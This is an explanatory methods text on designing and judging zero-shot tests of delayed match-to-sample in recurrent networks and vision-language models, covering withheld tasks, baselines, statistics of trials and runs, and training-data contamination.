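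In Levine and colleagues' second task, which is closer to matching, the network must judge whether two items belong to the same group. Before learning anything about a new set of items, the trained networks answered "different" for every pair except two copies of the same item. Fixed weights can evidently contain a rule for recognising sameness that works for new stimuli. But the two items appear together, so the network needs no memory of a sample, and its training included pairs of identical items. Levine and colleagues also tested networks on ordering and grouping in succession, but only after training them on both. They did not test whether a network that had learned only to order items could learn from feedback to judge whether they were the same.

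## Running and judging a held-out test

Driscoll and colleagues, Riveland and Pouget, and Miconi all withheld DMS from their networks' training, but they trained on different related tasks and gave the networks different help during the test, so their scores measure different things. An experimenter who makes these choices in advance can say what each possible score would mean before seeing any results.

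1. Write down the claim, including a score that would count against it. A vague claim will fit whichever measurement turns out well.
2. List every task that helps to build the system, including tasks used only to choose its size or learning rate. These choices can suit a network to a task it never trains on.
3. Remove DMS and its close relatives from the list. Otherwise the network may only have to adjust answers it already gives.
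4. Fix the help allowed in the test: instructions, solved examples, feedback, the number of trials, and whether the weights can change. Any of these can supply part of the rule.
5. Choose the baselines and work out the best shortcut. A score of 80% means little until one knows what a network without the skill would score.
6. Reserve a second withheld task and don't look at it until the design is final. Repeated looks at the first task let the experimenter fit the design to it.
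7. Decide how many networks to train and how many trials to give each, then report them all. The best of several runs overstates what the method usually achieves.

### Finding the relatives

The easiest relatives to find are tasks with the same answers reversed. With binary stimuli, the experimenter can compare the answers of all 16 possible tasks with those of DMS:

| Pairs on which the task agrees with DMS | Number of tasks | DMS score with that task's answers | DMS score with its answers reversed |
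| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 (DMS) | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 (DNMS) | 0% | 100% |

Without DMS and DNMS, as in Miconi's split, a network can't get more than 75% by copying or reversing a training task.

Other related tasks, such as delayed match-to-category (DMC), require the same comparison between categories. A network trained on DMC has already learned to hold one stimulus in memory, compare it with another and respond to a match.

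Training tasks that share only one step with DMS are easier to miss. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* puts its four matching tasks in one family and its delayed decision tasks in another, but the decision tasks also present two brief stimuli with a delay between them. Excluding tasks by family name would therefore leave practice at remembering a stimulus across a delay in the training set. It is safer to list the steps of every task (store, wait, compare, respond) and mark the ones that DMS also needs.

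A large task generator can produce longer tasks that contain the withheld task. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on up to 100,000 trials of randomly generated visual tasks. Its accuracy on separate tests of memory for location rose from 42% to 70%. But many of the generated tasks included a DMS step, in which the model had to compare two objects with irrelevant images in between. The gain may therefore come largely from practice at the tested skill.

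### How much to withhold

| Withheld | Relatives left in training | What success would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DMS | DNMS, DMC, DNMC | The network can combine a familiar comparison with a familiar response rule |
| DMS and DNMS | DMC, DNMC | It can compare exact stimuli after learning to compare categories |
| All four matching tasks | Delayed decisions, memory tasks | It can build a same/different judgement from other skills |

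Even the bottom row doesn't show that the network learned to compare from nothing, because delayed decisions also involve comparing. An experimenter could remove those too, but a network that has never practised any comparison may fail because it lacks the skills it needs to combine. Its failure would then be little evidence of how well it combines what it knows.

Running all three versions is more informative than running only one. If accuracy were 95% in the first, 92% in the second and 60% in the third, the network would be learning most of what it needed from the category tasks. With only two stimuli, the second and third versions are the same, because each stimulus is its own category.

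### Baselines

Testing an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the help given during the test. This baseline can be high. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) froze a recurrent core with random weights and trained only the connections into and out of it on 43 tasks made up of DMS comparisons. On 12 of these tasks, the network scored 78% when given symbolic descriptions of the stimuli, about the same as human participants, and 61% when given photographic images. The untrained baseline should therefore get the same feedback, trials and adjustable weights as the network under test.

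Training a network directly on DMS shows whether the architecture can learn the task, and that network's score is a practical ceiling for the held-out score. If the directly trained network reaches only 82%, a held-out score of 80% is nearly as good as one could expect.

The third baseline takes the network trained on the other tasks and trains all its weights on DMS. It measures transfer, which can be large even if the zero-shot score was poor. The experimenter should run it last, on copies of the network, because DMS is no longer a held-out task for a network that has trained on it.

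The accuracy of the best shortcut has to be calculated from the actual mix of trials. A rule that lets each stimulus contribute separately gets at most 75% of balanced trials right, as shown earlier, but a network that compares only categories can do better.

### Looking at the test task too often

Miconi tested his networks on DMS every ten generations, or about 100 times in each run. These tests did not change the genome, but an experimenter who watches the scores can stop a run when they are high, or keep whichever design happens to do well.

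If a network's true accuracy is 75% and the experimenter tests it 100 times, with 100 new trials each time, the best score will typically be about 85%, even though the network never improved. Selecting the best score probably contributed little to Miconi's result, because he reports the whole curve for six runs, and the networks also learned other withheld tasks.

Researchers can also end up changing the test in ways that favour the model. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe researchers who changed a standard control problem, in which a program learns to swing up a pendulum, while developing a learning algorithm for it. They added time limits and random restarts, which made exploration easier and hid a weakness of the algorithm. Carvalho and Lampinen recommend publishing a task before building the model meant to solve it, and testing models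 on tasks that played no part in their development. For DMS, this means fixing the delays, the share of matching trials and the distance between non-matching stimuli before training the first network.

If the claim is about DMS in particular, DMS should be the reserved task. The experimenter can use a different withheld task, such as responding in the opposite direction after a delay, to track progress during development, and run DMS once at the end.

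### How many trials

Suppose a network gets 80% correct on 100 trials, and the best shortcut gets 75%. The standard error of the shortcut's score, which measures how much it varies by chance from one test to another, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The network's lead of 5 points is only 1.15 standard errors. A network that used the shortcut would score 80% or more on about one such test in seven.

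By convention, researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in either direction about 5% of the time. For a gap of 5 points, this takes

0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 288

trials, so about 290. Even then, a network whose true accuracy is 80% would fall short about half the time, because its own score varies too. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the experimenter needs about 560 trials.

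### Why more trials don't replace more networks

An experimenter could easily run a million trials in a simulation, which would measure one network's accuracy almost perfectly. But a claim about a training method is about the networks it tends to produce, and these can differ greatly even when only their random starting weights differ. For example, when Bai and colleagues added heavy noise to their symbolic inputs, some of the networks never got past about 62% accuracy in training.

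If R networks do T trials each, the standard error of their average accuracy is roughly

√(B²/R + a(1 − a)/(RT))

where a is the average accuracy and B is the standard deviation of the networks' true accuracies. More trials shrink only the second term. With a at 0.8 and B at 0.1, one network with 1,000 trials gives a standard error of 10 points. Ten networks with 100 trials each give 3.4 points for the same total number of trials.

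Suppose five networks score 95%, 93%, 91%, 62% and 59% on 1,000 trials each, for an average of 80%. Pooling the 5,000 trials would give a standard error of about 0.6 points. Treating each network as one observation gives a standard error of 8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to above 100%. Three of the networks seem to have nearly mastered the task and two have not, so a report should list every run because the average is not close to any network's score.

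### Models that may have read about the task

The third step fails for large pretrained models because nobody can remove DMS from their training. Papers, textbooks and program code have described the task for decades, so training data drawn from much of the internet presumably includes the rule, its reversal and typical trials. A good score can show that the model follows a familiar instruction with new stimuli, but not that it worked out the rule itself.

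One way around this is to invent a rule. The experimenter could put eight objects in a random circular order, count a test object as correct only if it comes right after the sample in that order, and reveal the rule only through feedback. The model could not have learned that order from its training text. A standard DMS test would still be useful for checking that the model can see the objects and follow the format.

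The delay is also different for these models. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the important information in such tests stays in the model's input, so the model can look back at it without maintaining anything. DMS then becomes much like matching with the sample in view. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three models that simpler test, in which they chose which of two or three images was most similar to a sample. Matching with the sample in view is as useful a control for models as for animals.

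#### Studies that used DMS

Bai and colleagues gave four vision-language models the same 12 tasks as their human participants. In the plain DMS task, each model saw two consecutive images and judged whether the objects were in the same position. In harder versions, it made two comparisons on interleaved images, or used the result of one comparison to decide what to compare next.

The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was more accurate than people at comparing categories, identities and positions. Its lead was smallest on identity, where it scored 82.1% and people scored 81.4%. The human averages exclude participants who scored below 65% (60% on the hardest task), so they are probably higher than the averages for all participants.

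The models, however, had help from a prompt with each image that told them which feature to remember or which earlier image to compare it with. People saw such prompts during practice. A model that gets them on every trial doesn't have to keep track of the rule or of each image's role, so its score mostly measures how well it makes one comparison at a time.

Weng and colleagues tested somewhat older models on comparisons across blank frames or frames with distracting objects. On location comparisons across distractors, GPT-4o scored 78% and the other six models scored between 51% and 55%, where chance is 50%. Eight people averaged 90%, but with only five trials each.

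To find out why models failed, Weng and colleagues replaced the images with captions. The table shows the percentage correct for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model:

| Comparison | Images | Its own captions | Correct captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category, blank delay | 82 | 91 | 94 |
| Category, distractors | 78 | 83 | 86 |
| Location, blank delay | 52 | 70 | 96 |
| Location, distractors | 51 | 71 | 90 |

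With correct captions, the model could follow the rule and match locations across a delay, so its near-chance scores with images didn't come from a failure to understand the task. With its own captions, it regained much of the lost performance. It could therefore often identify the location in a single image, but didn't use that information properly when comparing several images.

#### Comparing with the wrong item

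In the n-back task, a subject sees a long series of items and reports whether each one matches the item n places earlier. The task resembles a chain of overlapping DMS trials in which the sample keeps changing. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which an X moved around a grid, shown as text or as an image. Each condition had 1,200 trials, half of them matches.

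The models did fairly well at 1-back with text but often dropped to near chance at 2-back and 3-back, especially with images. When asked only where the X was, the main vision-language model was right about 80% of the time with images and less often with text, so unreadable images were probably not the main cause of the drop.

Liang and colleagues then measured how strongly the model favoured "match" over "non-match" on each trial, and checked which earlier item best explained this preference. When the instruction was 2-back or 3-back, the preference tended to depend on whether the current item matched the one just before it. For example, if the X had been in the left corner and then twice in the right corner, the correct 2-back answer to the last grid would be "non-match", but the model would lean towards "match". The model was largely doing a different task, so a low score here doesn't mean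 that it had lost the item from two places back.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found a similar problem in text. Weaker models made errors consistent with a different n from the one they were given, even with detailed instructions and demonstrations.

Models can also fail in other ways. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 language models on series of letters. An n other than the one assigned best explained their answers in only 14 of 90 cases, all from small models at 4-back or above. At 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of letters that repeated one from a neighbouring position, such as three back, and to only 4% of other non-matches. A simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these repeats from true matches almost perfectly, so the models had the information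 but made little use of it.

The two studies may disagree because they gave the models different amounts of help. Gong's prompts contained three solved series and the correct answers to all earlier letters, whereas Liang and colleagues gave a brief instruction and no examples. The models and stimuli also differed, so only an experiment that varied the examples alone could show whether they explain the disagreement.

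Trials on which the test repeats a distractor, like those Shetty and Kreiman's model failed, would reveal both errors. Plain DMS would reveal neither, because nothing comes between the sample and the test, so a model that always compares the test with the previous item gets every trial right.

Repeating a test on one pretrained model doesn't provide independent runs. Liang and colleagues set their models to always choose the most likely answer, so repeating a trial exactly would produce the same response. Varying the wording and the stimuli shows how stable a result is, but the conclusion still applies only to the models tested.

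### The checklist applied to an invented result

Suppose a team reports that a recurrent network scored 84% on DMS without training on it, and concludes that the network can compare exact directions zero-shot. The stimuli were eight directions, 45° apart. The test direction matched the sample on half of the trials, and on the rest it was equally likely to be any of the other seven directions. The team withheld both DMS and DNMS from training, gave the network a written instruction but no feedback, and ran 200 trials.

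The claim and the help are clear, but DMC and DNMC stayed in training. Each category contains four directions, so four of the seven possible non-matching tests fall in the other category. A network that treated DMS as DMC would score

0.5 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 78.6%

With 200 trials, that score has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the reported 84% is 1.9 standard errors above the score, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

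The team trained five networks and reported the best. The five scored 84%, 79%, 78%, 77% and 72%, with an average of 78% and a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 83%. The shortcut's 78.6% is well inside that interval. The team had also checked DMS 30 times while adjusting the design, so even these scores may be too high.

Splitting the trials by type settles the matter:

| Trial type | Share of trials | Correct |
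| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 50% | 96% |
| Non-match, different category | 29% | 94% |
| Non-match, same category | 21% | 15% |

The networks were comparing categories. Networks trained directly on DMS reached 97%, so the architecture did not cause the errors. With further training on DMS, the five networks needed about 300 trials each to reach 90%, compared with 6,000 for networks that started from scratch. The claim of exact zero-shot comparison fails, but the faster learning is good evidence of transfer.

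To retest the original claim, the team could withhold all four matching tasks, fix the design using a different withheld task, and train ten new networks with 400 test trials each. Suppose the networks average 90% correct, with a standard deviation of 5 points between networks. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 86.4% to 93.6%, well above the category shortcut's score. But a network that mistook neighbouring directions for matches would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/7 = 85.7%, barely below the interval. The team would therefore still have to report accuracy on neighbouring directions separately before claiming that the networks compare directions exactly.
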